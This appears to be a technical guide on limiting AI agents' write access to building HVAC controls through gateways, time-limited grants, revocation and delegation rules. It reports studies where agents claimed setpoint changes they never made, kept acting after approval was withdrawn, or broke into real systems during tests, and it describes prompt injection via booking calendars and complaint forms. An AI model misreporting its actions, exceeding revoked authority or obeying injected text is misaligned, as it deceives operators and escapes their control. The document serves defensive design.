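| 13:12 | 21.0 °C | Accepted: 2.0 °C of changes in the past hour |
| 13:25 | 21.5 °C | Refused: would make 2.5 °C of changes in an hour |
| 13:26 | Release | Accepted: the setpoint returns to 23.0 °C |

At 13:25 the agent tried to undo part of its own change, but the hourly limit blocked it. The guard should therefore always let the agent release its own command, without applying checks 2 to 6. If the guard treated a release as an ordinary change, an operator's recent override would block the release and leave the agent's old command in its slot. Where a sudden return to normal could cause harm, the gateway can move the value back in steps before releasing the command.

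| Check | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed point | Commands to equipment outside the task | Effects that spread from an allowed point to other equipment |
| Permitted range | Extreme values, such as 72 from a model that confuses Fahrenheit with Celsius | Values that are normally fine but wrong today |
| Recent human action | An agent undoing what an operator has just done | Changes the gateway cannot see, such as a valve turned by hand |
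| Step size | Sudden jumps | A long series of small steps |
| Hourly and cumulative limits | Fast drift and repeated swings up and down | Small changes to many points, unless the guard also adds them together |
| Waiting time | Several changes before the first has had any effect | Plant that responds more slowly than the waiting time |
| Read-back | Commands that the controller accepted but did not apply | Equipment that doesn't move, such as a stuck damper |

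Steps of 1.0 °C every ten minutes could change the setpoint by 6 °C in an hour, so the hourly limit is what slows the agent down. The permitted range keeps the agent from moving the setpoint too far in either direction, but without a cumulative limit it could still move the setpoint up and down all night, wearing out valves and dampers.

None of these limits would stop the agent from raising the 388 office setpoints by one degree each. The guard also needs a limit on how many points the agent can change at once. It must finish handling one request before it starts the next, because otherwise two requests could both pass the check before either counts towards the total.

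Whether the guard can detect human action depends on what the controllers record. BACnet has a property for the source of the last command at each level, as Elipse's *timeValue.valueSourceArray* notes, but Chipkin's *What the Time Value Object Is* lists it as optional. Where it is missing, the gateway can compare the current value with the one it last read. If the values differ and no scheduled change accounts for the difference, the guard should treat the change as human.

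How long an agent waits before checking a change should depend on how quickly the plant responds. Engineers describe slow responses with a time constant, τ. In a simple system, the share of the final effect visible after time t is 1 − e^(−t/τ). The test chamber in Joo and Kim's study has a time constant of about three hours, so only about 5% of a change's effect would be visible after ten minutes, and about 28% after an hour. An agent that checked after ten minutes could easily conclude that its command had failed and send another.

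The guard reads the point back twice because a written value may not last. A chiller manual, ManualsLib's *4.3 Priority assignment*, warns that BACnet permits writes to some values that the chiller treats as read-only, and that the chiller's program then restores the previous value. An immediate read-back could still show the agent's value, so the guard reads the point again later to detect the reversal.

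An owner should not assume that a product includes these checks. *rusty-bacnet-mcp* (jscott3201, 2026) is a small open-source program that connects AI agents to BACnet. It refused all writes by default, which is sensible, but one setting could enable them. In the May version, lists of permitted points, limits on priority levels and an audit log were planned but not yet implemented.

### A trial on a real plant

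Joo and Kim's study, published in October 2026, is the most direct evidence on how a guard and an agent work together. The plant in the study, at the Korea Institute of Energy Research, supplies very dry air to a test chamber. An industrial controller runs its commercial equipment, which includes a chiller, an air handler and a rotor filled with drying material. Several research groups use the plant every day.

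Most of the study tested how well models understand the plant, without letting them control it. Joo and Kim built nine tasks from the plant's records. In five, the model had to interpret readings, such as those from a humidity sensor with a misleading label, and in the other four it had to diagnose real incidents. They tested four open-weight models, which an owner can run on site, ranging from Qwen3.5-9B (9 billion parameters) to GLM-5.2 (about 750 billion).

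A written description of the plant, about 45,000 characters long, helped all four models. They avoided the most tempting mistake in 80.2% of trials with the description, up from 60.5% when they had only the names and units of the points. The size of the gain is uncertain (95% confidence interval: 3 to 38 percentage points), and it came mainly from tasks whose answers the description largely stated. On a broader score, the smallest model with the description did better than the largest without it. When the models could search the operating journal, they did so in only 4 of 80 diagnosis trials.

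Joo and Kim then gave agents write access to one setpoint in each of 14 live runs. GLM-5.2 performed both tasks below, and gpt-5.6-sol, a closed model from OpenAI, performed the dew-point task.

| | Dew-point task | Temperature task |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Raise the dew point of the air leaving the chamber to between −24 and −21 °C | Raise the chamber's temperature by 0.6 °C, with 0.3 to 0.9 °C counting as success |
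| Permitted setpoint | Air handler humidity, 3 to 7% | Supply-air temperature, 15 to 21 °C |
| Runs that reached the target band | 8 of 8 | 4 of 6 |
| Time from first command | 15 to 21 minutes | 57 to 65 minutes |

The two unsuccessful runs started while the chamber was still warm from daytime experiments. The agent sent no command for three hours in one run, and the other run ended after 41 minutes. Joo and Kim conclude that neither run shows whether the target could be reached.

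The 12 successes are encouraging, but the tasks were simple, with one setpoint to adjust and a target chosen so that the plant could reach it. It is also unclear how much of the warming in the four successful temperature runs the agents caused, and other influences may have helped. The chamber warms by 0.15 to 0.2 °C for each degree the supply-air setpoint is raised, and the guard limited the cumulative change to 3 °C. With a three-hour time constant, a 3 °C increase would warm the chamber by less than 0.2 °C in the first hour.

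The agents sent 61 commands to the guard, which blocked 25 (41%). Fifteen of those targeted a setpoint that the run did not allow, nine exceeded the cumulative limit, and one was too large a step. Setpoints changed only through the guard, and after each run the software restored the original value and read it back.

The agents' instructions did not specify which setpoint they could change or what the limits were, so the agents had to learn both from refused commands. An agent that knew its limits would probably have fewer commands refused. The refused commands were reasonable. Eleven of the 15 were for the chilled-water setpoint, which should be adjusted together with the supply-air setpoint, according to the plant's documentation. An agent that understands a plant will try to use everything connected to its goal, so even a competent agent needs a list of permitted points.

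The limits also have to fit the task. A limit of 3 °C on cumulative change allows the chamber to eventually warm by only about 0.5 °C, but the agent's goal was 0.6 °C. In one temperature run, the agent kept requesting further changes after reaching the limit, and the run stopped after five consecutive refusals.

The trial did not test every check. No person wrote to the plant during the runs, so the guard never had to protect an operator's change, and none of the 25 refusals came from the permitted range, the hourly limit or the waiting time. The trial also used only one plant, which served a test chamber, and had few runs of each kind. An occupied building with hundreds of zones would raise problems that could not occur in this trial, such as tenants who disagree about the temperature.

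The agents' reports were much less reliable than their control of the plant. In at least four of the 14 runs, an agent reported setpoint changes it had not made. In one temperature run, GLM-5.2 sent no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes, four of them with read-back values. It twice found the setpoint unchanged and attributed this to the plant.

In GLM-5.2's runs, 24 to 68% of factual claims had no support in the information the model had at that point, compared with 4 to 19% for gpt-5.6-sol, which read the plant's data every time it responded. In two of GLM-5.2's runs, the researchers put current readings in every prompt and asked again whenever the model answered without using a tool. In those runs, 31 to 38% of claims were unsupported, compared with 47 to 59% in similar runs without these measures, although the two runs were also shorter. Newer models may do better,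 but staff should still confirm changes using the gateway's read-back rather than the agent's message.

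## Granting authority for one task and a limited time

A grant sets the limits that a guard enforces during a single task. It is a record that gives one agent specific permissions on specific points for a fixed period. When the period ends, the agent should lose its permissions and the building should return to its normal settings. Most access systems revoke the permissions but don't restore the settings.

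### What a grant contains

Suppose an events manager books all of floor 6 in the example building for a meeting at 09:00 on Tuesday and asks the agent to cool the rooms beforehand. In this example, the schedule sets the floor's 12 zone setpoints to 22.0 °C at 06:00 (earlier examples used 23.0 °C). The grant might contain these entries:

| Field | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The comfort agent, under its own identity | Stops other programs from using the grant |
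| Requester | The events manager, by name | Lets the gateway check what this person may ask for |
| Task | Pre-cool floor 6 for the 09:00 meeting on Tuesday | Explains the grant to the approver and later reviewers |
| Points | 12 zone setpoints, listed by device and object number | Keeps the agent away from other equipment |
| Allowed operations | Read, write and release | Rules out editing schedules or passing the grant on |
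| Value limits | 20.5 to 22.0 °C | Prevents rooms from becoming very cold |
| Rate limits | Steps of 0.5 °C, at least 15 minutes apart in each zone | Gives staff time to notice a mistake |
| Priority level | 12 | Lets operators overrule the agent at level 8 |
| Start | Tuesday 06:30, local time | Prevents cooling overnight |
| Expiry | Tuesday 09:30, local time | Ends the agent's authority soon after the meeting starts |
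| Approver | The duty engineer, by name | Makes one person answerable for the decision |
| State to restore | Release level 12; where a zone has no priority array, write the value the schedule now requires | Returns the floor to normal |

The gateway blocks any action the grant does not list, so the agent cannot lower the supply-air temperature, even if that would cool the floor faster. It also cannot write to a thirteenth zone that an engineer adds on Monday night.

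VOLTTRON's *actuator.agent module* describes a form of time-limited write access in which a program reserves devices for stated periods. Each reservation lists the requester, the task, its priority and the devices. It does not limit which points the program can write to or what values it can set, because its main purpose is to stop two programs from controlling the same device at once. By default, VOLTTRON also accepts writes to devices that nobody has reserved, so an owner who wants to block such writes has to change that setting.

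The gateway can enforce the numbers in a grant but not the task description. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that no widely adopted vocabulary exists for stating an approved purpose in a form that servers can enforce. Whoever writes the grant therefore has to express the purpose through numeric limits. For example, the upper limit of 22.0 °C prevents the agent from warming the floor under a grant meant for pre-cooling.

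Listing points by number shows exactly what the engineer approved. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 security advisories about approvals in three AI agent products. In 12 cases, the product did something the approval did not cover, such as running a command with arguments that the user had not seen. In the other five, something changed after the approval, such as the contents of an approved script. The same could happen in a building if a technician replaced a controller after the approval and one of the approved object numbers then referred to a point in a different room. The gateway should therefore record which version of the point list the engineer approved, and suspend the grant if the list changes.

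### From request to review

With just-in-time access, the agent has no write permission until the task is about to start. For the Tuesday meeting, the sequence might be:

1. Request: at 16:10 on Monday, the agent submits the proposed grant.
2. Policy check: fixed code compares the request with the most this agent may ever do, what the events manager may ask for, and an engineer's template for pre-cooling tasks. It refuses a request that exceeds any of them.
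3. Approval: the duty engineer approves the grant at 16:25 and completes a second login check.
4. Credential: at 06:30 on Tuesday, the agent receives a credential that works only for this grant and expires at 09:30.
5. Use: the agent lowers the setpoints to 21.5 °C at 06:30, 21.0 °C at 06:45 and 20.5 °C at 07:00. The guard checks each request.
6. Release: just before 09:30, the gateway stops accepting new values and releases the agent's commands.
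7. Expiry: at 09:30, the credential stops working. The gateway reads the 12 points again and closes the grant only if none still holds the agent's command.
8. Review: that afternoon, an engineer compares what the agent did with what the grant allowed.

The agent needs a way to prove its identity before it has a credential for the task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends keeping the agent's permanent identity separate from the task credential, so that the identity only lets the agent request authority. Someone who stole that identity could submit requests but could not change a setpoint without being granted authority.

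A grant does not always need a person's approval. In the example building, a grant for one or two zones affects only those rooms, so the policy could approve it automatically. A grant for all 12 zones also sends colder air to floor 5, which is a good reason to ask the duty engineer to approve it.

If nobody approves the request by 06:30, the agent gets no credential and the rooms stay at 22.0 °C. This is a safe failure for a comfort task, but it would annoy the events manager, and CISA and its co-authors warn that slow approval leads people to find ways around the system.

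The engineer can use the review to narrow the next grant. If the agent never went below 21.0 °C and the rooms were comfortable, the engineer can raise the lower limit in the template. If the gateway refused several requests, the agent may have misunderstood the task, or the template may be too restrictive.

### Why expiry does not undo a command

When a credential expires, the gateway stops accepting the agent's requests, but controllers keep the values they already hold. If the credential expired at 09:30 on Tuesday and nothing released the commands, the 20.5 °C at level 12 would keep overriding the schedule, like the forgotten override in the previous section. Floor 6 would go on cooling empty rooms all night, even though the access log would show that the agent's authority ended on time.

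The agent cannot fix this itself, because releasing a command also requires permission. In VOLTTRON, for example, a program must have a current reservation to return a device to its default state. If the reservation expires first, the program gets an error when it tries. When a more important task displaces a running one, VOLTTRON gives the displaced program a grace period, 60 seconds by default, to clean up. That is enough time to release 12 setpoints, but only if the program is still running and detects that it has been displaced.

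The gateway therefore needs its own authority to release or restore values, and that authority must not expire with the grant. It can cover only the points that the agent has changed, and only their return to normal. Releasing the commands on floor 6 raises the setpoints, which reduces the demand for cooling, so the gateway can release all 12 zones at once.

If the gateway releases a zone while one of the agent's writes is still on its way to the controller, the write can arrive after the release and put 20.5 °C back. The gateway should therefore stop accepting new values, wait for pending writes to finish, release the commands and then read the points. If a command remains, the gateway should keep the grant open for cleanup only and call the duty engineer.

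### The worst outcome compared with a standing account

Suppose the agent misuses the pre-cooling grant as badly as the limits allow. It lowers all 12 setpoints as fast as it can, reaching 20.5 °C at 07:00, and holds them there until 09:30. People on floors 5 and 6 are chilly at the start of the day, and the building wastes some electricity.

Suppose the agent has a standing account that can write to all 400 zone setpoints, and the only limit is that the controllers accept values from 10 to 32 °C. The agent could set every zone to 10 °C at 19:00 on Friday, and it might be 07:00 on Monday before anyone notices.

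A rough way to compare the two is to multiply the number of zones by how far the setpoint is from its scheduled value and by how long the difference lasts.

| | Pre-cooling grant | Standing account |
|---|---|---|
| Zones | 12 | 400 |
| Largest error | 1.5 °C | 18 °C below the weekend value of 28 °C |
| Duration | 3 hours, including the steps down | 60 hours |
| Total error | About 50 zone-degree-hours | 432,000 zone-degree-hours |
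| Likely physical result | Chilly rooms on two floors for a morning | Cooling at full capacity all weekend, and a very cold building on Monday |

The ratio is more than 8,000 to one. It exaggerates the difference in room temperature, because the cooling plant could not bring the building down to 10 °C. But it leaves out failures that only the standing account can cause, such as the effect on the server room of raising hundreds of office setpoints at once.

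Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, found a similar but smaller difference for office agents at an invented company. Noyan listed 15 permissions, such as reading a database or sending external email, and weighted them by risk. Giving an agent only its department's permissions, instead of all 15, reduced the weighted exposure by 27.9%. Limiting it further to the permissions that a small language model predicted for each task raised the reduction to 84.4%. But 21 of the 100 test tasks lost at least one permission they needed, more than double the 10% limit Noyan had set in advance for practical use. The exposure measure also counts these wrong refusals as improvements.

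A building should be able to get the benefit with fewer wrong refusals, because it has fewer tasks and they often repeat. An engineer can write one template for pre-cooling and correct it after a few mornings of use, so no model has to predict which permissions the task needs.

The time limit gives only partial protection against prompt injection. The pre-cooling grant is active for three of the 168 hours in a week, so an injection that arrives at a random moment will rarely arrive while the agent has write access. But malicious text in a booking calendar can stay there until the agent reads it with an active grant, and an attacker could even book the meeting that causes the agent to request one. The limits on points and values still apply in both cases, so an owner should not accept looser limits in exchange for a shorter grant.

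### Choosing how long a grant lasts

When a room's temperature changes slowly, the agent's authority has to start early enough for the room to respond. An engineer can estimate a room's time constant from past records by finding how long the room took to complete 63% of a temperature change. Many rooms respond faster than Joo and Kim's test chamber, which took about three hours.

The table uses the formula for slow responses from the previous section. It assumes that the agent needs 30 minutes to step the setpoint down and that the room should complete 80% of the change by 09:00.

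| Time constant | Time to complete 80% | Latest start | Effect remaining two hours after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 48 minutes | 07:42 | 2% |
| 1 hour | 1 hour 37 minutes | 06:53 | 14% |
| 3 hours | 4 hours 50 minutes | 03:40 | 51% |

Starting at 06:30 is therefore early enough for rooms with a time constant of up to about 75 minutes. For a room with a three-hour time constant, the agent would have to start at 03:40, when nobody is watching.

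One solution is to set separate limits on how long the agent may write and how long the gateway holds the result. In the slow room, the agent could have write permission from 03:40 to 04:15, enough for three steps, and the gateway could then hold 20.5 °C until 09:30. The agent would have less time to make mistakes, but it could not correct the setpoint if the morning turned out cooler than forecast. Letting the agent release its commands at any time solves most of this problem.

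The last column of the table shows that the slow room still has half of the cooling effect two hours after release, although its setpoint is back to normal. An agent that starts a new task under the next grant at 11:30 should therefore take the current temperature into account. An engineer who reviews the first task at 10:00 will not yet have seen all its effects.

### If a connection fails during the task

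The right response depends on which connection fails. If the gateway loses contact with the agent at 07:40, it can still control the zones. For pre-cooling, it can reasonably hold the last setpoints until 09:30, since the guests are still coming. If the task requires the agent to keep adjusting the plant, the gateway should release the commands after a short time without contact. The grant should state which response applies, because the gateway cannot determine this when the connection fails.

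Losing contact with the controllers is more serious, because the gateway cannot release anything. The controllers keep holding 20.5 °C until the connection returns or the missing heartbeat triggers their own program. After reconnecting, the gateway should read the points before writing anything, since an operator may have changed them from a local panel.

The gateway may restart, so it needs a stored copy of every active grant and of every value it has to restore. If it comes back at 10:00, it must first release the commands whose grant ended at 09:30.

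If the gateway can reach the controllers but not the server that holds approvals, it will not receive notice that an engineer has revoked a grant. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of agents, recommends stating the longest acceptable delay before a revocation takes effect. For high-risk permissions, it also recommends short grants and a live check with the server. In the example building, the gateway might let a comfort task continue for ten minutes without the server, but immediately refuse any command to stop a chiller.

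### Revoking a grant at once

To revoke a grant, the gateway has to refuse further writes, cancel any that are waiting and release the agent's existing commands, because telling the agent to stop helps but is not enough.

Santos-Grueiro tested this with five language models on 18 office-style tasks. The models' instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through each task, the researcher withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. Each model had 36 such runs, though the provider's safety filter stopped some of Claude Fable 5's.

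| Model | Completed without authority, no notice | Completed without authority, with notice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

The strongest models nearly always obeyed a notice that reached them. Without one, they often had no way to learn of the change, so most of these failures do not show disobedience. But they often did not reread the current state even when doing so would have revealed the change. A tool for checking the approval reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised completions from 25 to 2, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 still had 22 with it.

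Santos-Grueiro's remedy is to check authority in the same operation that makes the change. In a building, the gateway should look up the grant immediately before each write instead of relying on a check it made at 06:30. If the approvals are on another server, that server can issue a permission that covers one exact write. That permission can remain valid after a revocation, so it should expire within seconds. If a revocation takes a minute to reach the gateway, the rate limits allow the agent to lower each zone by at most one more 0.5 °C step.

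An engineer may also need to revoke more than one grant. When Santos-Grueiro's gate blocked coding agents from publishing to a production system, most of them published to a test system for which they had separate permission. This was correct, because their instructions allowed it. But a building agent that loses its grant for floor 6 might turn to another active grant that includes the supply-air temperature. The operator's screen should therefore offer a way to stop either one task or everything one agent is doing.

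Revoking authority should be much easier than granting it. Any operator on duty should be able to revoke a grant without approval, since a mistake usually just leaves a meeting room too warm. Operators also need a way to pause a grant while they investigate. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) distinguishes the authority an agent has received from the part it can use at the moment. A gateway could therefore suspend the agent's write access when a sensor's values don't match the agent's readings, but leave the grant in place until somebody finds out why.

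### Why break-glass access stays with people

An agent's belief that there is an emergency is a poor reason to give it more authority, because the belief may come from a faulty sensor or a malicious work order. If the agent could use break-glass access, a visitor who typed "the server room is on fire" into a complaint form might cause the agent to bypass every limit in its grant. A person can make the same mistake, but can also walk to the room or telephone someone there.

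An agent that detects a real emergency should raise an alarm, which needs no write access. The conventional safety controls and the staff can then respond.

Emergency access for staff must also work when the agent does not. Neubauer and colleagues' minimum requirements for using a language model in HVAC operations include an operator override that is independent of the model. The override should not depend on the gateway either, because the gateway itself may have failed. When an operator uses the override, the gateway should suspend every grant on the same equipment as soon as it can detect the change, so that the agent does not mistake the change for a fault and try to correct it.

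### Whether continuous optimisation needs standing access

A vendor may object that short grants suit occasional tasks, such as cooling a floor before a meeting, but not software that adjusts a building's systems all day. Such software saves energy through many small changes, and repeatedly asking for permission would interrupt that work and tire the staff.

An agent that makes frequent changes does not need permanent authority, even though nobody should have to approve each change. *ThermoLLM* (2026) describes a language model that controls five zones in a simulated building. Every 15 minutes, the model plans the heating and cooling setpoints for the next 75 minutes, but the controller applies only the first 15 minutes of each plan. If the model returns an invalid answer or the connection to it fails, fixed rules choose the setpoints instead. The same rules can take over for a while if the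 model's authority is renewed late.

An owner could let such an agent work under renewable short grants, a narrow standing grant, or approval by exception.

| | Renewable short grants | Narrow standing grant | Approval by exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it works | Each grant lasts a day, and fixed checks decide whether to renew it | The grant has strict limits but no end date | The agent acts freely within a small range and asks a person about anything outside it |
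| Work for staff | A periodic review, and any failed renewals | One approval, plus reviews that somebody has to remember | Depends on how often the agent asks |
| If everyone forgets about it | Writing stops at the next missed review | Writing continues | Writing within the small range continues |
| Main weakness | Renewal may become a formality | The grant may outlive its purpose | People may approve out of habit |
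| Suitable use | Comfort setpoints | Light levels in meeting rooms | Central setpoints that the agent seldom needs to change |

Renewable short grants are probably the best default for comfort setpoints. The gateway could renew a grant each morning if the point list is unchanged, the agent's last commands all read back correctly and no operator has complained. A person could review the arrangement once a month, and renewals would stop if a review were missed. Without the monthly review, this would be standing access with a daily check, which is still safer than standing access alone.

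If the gateway releases every command when a grant ends and the renewed grant starts a minute later, the setpoints will jump back and forth every day. The renewed grant should be able to take over existing commands that are within its limits.

The engineer should also measure the limits from a fixed value or from the schedule, as the pre-cooling grant does, rather than from wherever the last grant left the setpoint. If each grant let the agent move a setpoint up to 1.5 °C from its current value, five consecutive grants without a release could leave it 7.5 °C from normal, even though the agent obeyed every grant.

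A narrow standing grant can make sense where the worst result is trivial and an interruption would be noticeable, as with lights. There is also a case for somewhat broader grants in general. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that broad authority helps an agent complete its task, and that estimates of what a task needs can be too narrow as well as too broad. But it also notes that injected instructions can exploit spare authority, and that agents often choose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do. If a grant proves too narrow, its owner can widen one limit in the template, which is better than giving the agent a permanent account.

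### Passing a grant to a sub-agent

Some agents divide a task among sub-agents. ASD's ACSC and its partners want any such delegation to have an explicit expiry time and a recorded chain of grants.

The pre-cooling grant does not allow delegation. Suppose the owner writes another version that does, and that allows 36 setpoint changes in total, three for each zone. The main agent assigns the six east-side zones to one sub-agent and the six west-side zones to another. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* requires a sub-agent's permissions, scope, budget and end time to stay within those of its parent.

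| Limit | Main agent's grant | Acceptable for the east sub-agent | Not acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 12 zone setpoints | 6 east zone setpoints | The same 6 plus the supply-air temperature |
| Operations | Read, write, release | Read, write, release | Edit the schedule |
| Values | 20.5 to 22.0 °C | 21.0 to 22.0 °C | 20.0 to 22.0 °C |
| Changes | 36 | 18 | 40 |
| Expiry | 09:30 | 08:45 | 10:00 |

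The sub-agents have to share the allowance. If two sub-agents each received 20 changes, neither would exceed the limit of 36, but together they could make 40. The gateway also has to apply the 15-minute wait to each zone, not to each agent. Otherwise, two sub-agents with access to the same zone could take turns and change it every seven and a half minutes.

*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves that a chain of delegations cannot increase authority if every step keeps or narrows it. The proof starts with the original grant and goes one step at a time. If one grant is within the original, the next must be too, because it is no wider than the one before.

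The proof depends on conditions that a real system may not meet. Each credential must contain the actual limits, such as the six zones and the 21.0 °C minimum, because a label like "HVAC write" does not show whether one grant is narrower than another. The gateway must be able to check those limits, and it must deduct each change from the shared allowance in a single operation so that two sub-agents cannot both use the last remaining change.

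*AGENTCAP* (2026) proposes a system in which a request to widen authority is invalid in form. The system checks every link from the sub-agent back to the original grant, including whether someone has revoked it, and does not rely on earlier checks. If an engineer revokes the main agent's grant at 08:00, both sub-agents also lose their authority. Speed should not be a problem. *Access Control for Agentic AI* cites a test of another system, cA2A, in which each link took about 0.22 milliseconds to check, far less than a typical read takes on a shared controller cable.

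An agent can be allowed to use its authority without being allowed to delegate it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) observes that an agent may be able to do a job without being able to judge which other agents are capable or trustworthy. The owner can therefore decide which permissions an agent may delegate, and to which kinds of sub-agent. For example, a sub-agent that reads tenants' messages to find out when people will arrive needs no write permission. Under *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, the original grant also sets how many levels of delegation are allowed, and every delegation must state its purpose. One level is probably enough for most building tasks.

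Buildings have used chains of permissions before. *WAVE* (Andersen, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a building owner, a tenant company and its employees, with separate permissions for one floor's HVAC, lights and doors. The system had controlled 800 devices for two years when the paper was published. It predates agents based on language models, but the same structure would let a tenant's agent cool the tenant's own floor and no other.

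If a sub-agent needs more authority than its parent has, it must request a new grant, which goes through the same policy check and approval as any other. The gateway should link every command, whichever agent sent it, to the original grant. The gateway can then release all 12 zones at 09:30, even if the sub-agents that changed them have already shut down.

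## Identifying the agent and enforcing its limits outside the model

The pre-cooling grant for floor 6 lists 12 setpoints and a range of 20.5 to 22.0 °C. If an engineer only copies these limits into the agent's prompt, the model can still violate them. It receives the limits as text, along with tenants' messages, work orders and readings, and generates its next action from all of it. No step in that process compares a proposed setpoint of 19.0 °C with the 20.5 °C minimum and blocks the command.

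The strongest models follow most instructions to stay within a limit, but an agent that acts every fifteen minutes makes about 35,000 decisions a year. If it ignored a limit once in a thousand decisions, it would break the limit about 35 times a year, at unpredictable times. ASD's ACSC and its partners also warn that agents may bypass their instructions to reach a goal and may behave differently during an evaluation, so a written limit is not dependable even if the agent obeys it in tests.

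Something outside the model therefore has to reject the command. To do that well, it needs to identify which agent sent the command and who asked for it.

### Why the agent needs its own identity

The quickest way to connect an agent is to give it an operator's login or the account that the vendor's technicians already use. An agent with an operator's login can do everything the operator can, including writing at level 8. The gateway can't distinguish the agent's changes from the operator's, so the guard's check for recent human action stops working. The owner also can't cut off the agent without locking out the operator.

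If a vendor's shared account has the same password at every customer, someone who steals it from one building can log in at all the others. ASD's ACSC and its partners use a hypothetical purchasing agent to show how such access can go unnoticed. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, then uses the agent's access to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit log looks normal because it shows these actions as the work of a trusted agent.

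The same guide recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic keys or certificates and keeping a register of approved agents. Staff periodically compare the register with the agents that are running, and systems refuse any key that is not in it. For most buildings, the register would fit on one page, and it could list each agent's supplier, its key, the computer it runs on and the person responsible for it. The comparison would catch, for example, an agent that is still connecting three months after its trial ended.

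The program that runs the model should hold the key and keep it out of the text the model reads, because a model can repeat anything in that text. A vendor can then replace the model without changing the agent's identity, so the register should also record the model's version.

No international standard exists yet for identifying AI agents. In July 2026, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) announced a group to work on one, with meetings planned for November 2026 and January 2027. *What ITU’s New Trust Framework for Agentic AI Means for Building Automation*, a trade article, argues that the building industry needs to know which agent is acting, on whose authority and within what boundaries. An owner can already identify the agent with ordinary certificates, but establishing whose authority it is acting on is harder.

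### How a tenant can borrow the agent's authority

Suppose the office manager of a company on floor 5 has no account in the building control system but can message the comfort agent. At 16:00 on Friday the manager writes, "Please keep our floor at 22 °C until Monday." Nobody will be there over the weekend, and the schedule would normally let the floor drift up to 28 °C. The agent has a renewable grant for comfort setpoints, and its developer trained it to carry out reasonable requests.

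| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Is the sender a tenant of floor 5? | Yes |
| Does the command carry the comfort agent's key? | Yes |
| Does the agent's grant cover floor 5 setpoints? | Yes |
| Is 22 °C within the permitted range? | Yes |
| May this tenant order weekend cooling? | Nobody checked |

The floor runs its cooling all weekend at the landlord's expense. This is the confused deputy problem from the May guidance, and it can happen without a stolen password or hidden instruction.

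The gateway can prevent this by allowing only actions that fall within the agent's permissions, the requester's permissions and the grant. If the lease lets the tenant adjust floor 5 by up to two degrees during working hours, the gateway refuses the weekend request and sends it to the duty engineer. The agent could still make the same change for the facilities manager.

The messaging system, not the model, should supply the requester's name. It should take the name from the tenant's login and send it to the gateway in a signed record that the model cannot edit. If the model filled in a "requested by" field from the conversation, a tenant could write, "I'm asking on behalf of the facilities manager," and the model might record the manager as the requester.

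Requests from several people are more difficult. Suppose the facilities manager tells the agent to deal with the morning's complaints, and one of them asks for weekend cooling. The request reaches the gateway with the manager's permissions, which allow weekend cooling even if the complainant's do not. The agent could handle each complaint in a separate session with only the complainant's permissions, but it would then miss connections between complaints from rooms on the same duct. A workable compromise is to let one session read all the complaints and draft changes, and to start a separate session, with the right person's permissions, for each change the agent will make itself.

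### Where a limit can be enforced

An owner can place limits at several points between the model and the equipment. They differ in what they can distinguish.

| Place | Agent | Task | Point | Value | Way around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's tool list | Yes | If someone rebuilds the list for each task | Only with narrow tools | Only if the tool's code checks it | Another tool, such as one that runs code |
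| Gateway | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | A second route to the controllers, or a change to the gateway's settings |
| Supervisory-server account | If the agent has its own | Rarely | Often, at least by area | Sometimes | BACnet writes sent directly to a controller |
| Network filter | Only by its computer's address | No | Only by inspecting messages | Only by inspecting messages | A permitted device that passes messages on |
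| Ordinary controller | No | No | Same rules for every sender | Only the range it accepts | Any connection to the network |
| Hard-wired interlock | No | No | One piece of equipment | One physical condition | Rewiring or a wrong setting |

The tool list is the easiest limit to set up. In *OptAgent*, Jiang, Xu and Dong (2026) built 11 specialist agents that share 72 tools for modelling and controlling a simulated building. Each agent has a configuration file that names the tools it may use. An agent that forecasts energy use needs no tool for writing setpoints, so leaving that tool off its list prevents it from changing a setpoint by mistake.

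How much a tool list restricts an agent depends on how broad each tool is. A general "write property" tool covers every writable point on the network. A "set meeting-room temperature" tool whose code accepts only 12 room names and a small temperature range is much safer. Even narrow tools offer little protection if the agent can run its own programs on a computer connected to the controllers, because those programs can send BACnet messages directly.

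Accounts on the supervisory server are worth setting up as an extra layer, because they use roles and areas that the operators already know.

A basic network filter checks addresses and port numbers, which identify the program a message is for. BACnet over an ordinary office network normally uses port 47808 for both reads and writes, so a filter that doesn't inspect the messages has to allow both or block both. *Why BAS Engineers Need a Cybersecurity Design Guide* (2026) describes devices from one vendor, Cimetrics, that sit between sections of a building's network and apply BACnet rules to the traffic. The article promotes the vendor's guide, but the arrangement is sound and follows IEC 62443. A filter that identifies senders by address still can't distinguish between two agents on the same computer.

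A hard-wired interlock is a switch or relay in the equipment's own electrical circuit. If the freeze switch from the earlier example interrupts the power to the fan, no network message can keep the fan running. But some freeze switches only report to a controller, which runs a program to stop the fan, and a network override might defeat that program. Both types may appear as "freeze protection" in the point list, so an electrician needs to check the wiring. Interlocks suit equipment that an agent must never control. They can't enforce the limits of a task, because a switch set to trip at 3 °C does so whether or not the agent had permission to cool the room.

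These layers add little protection if they can all fail together. If the tool list, the gateway and the agent run on the same computer, someone who takes over that computer can change all three. The gateway should run on a separate machine that the agent can't log in to.

### Network reach is a permission

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration gave the models internet access. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

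The testers' description of the environment had no effect on what the models could reach. Better judgement by the models would have helped, but a correctly closed network would have prevented the break-ins regardless of what the models believed.

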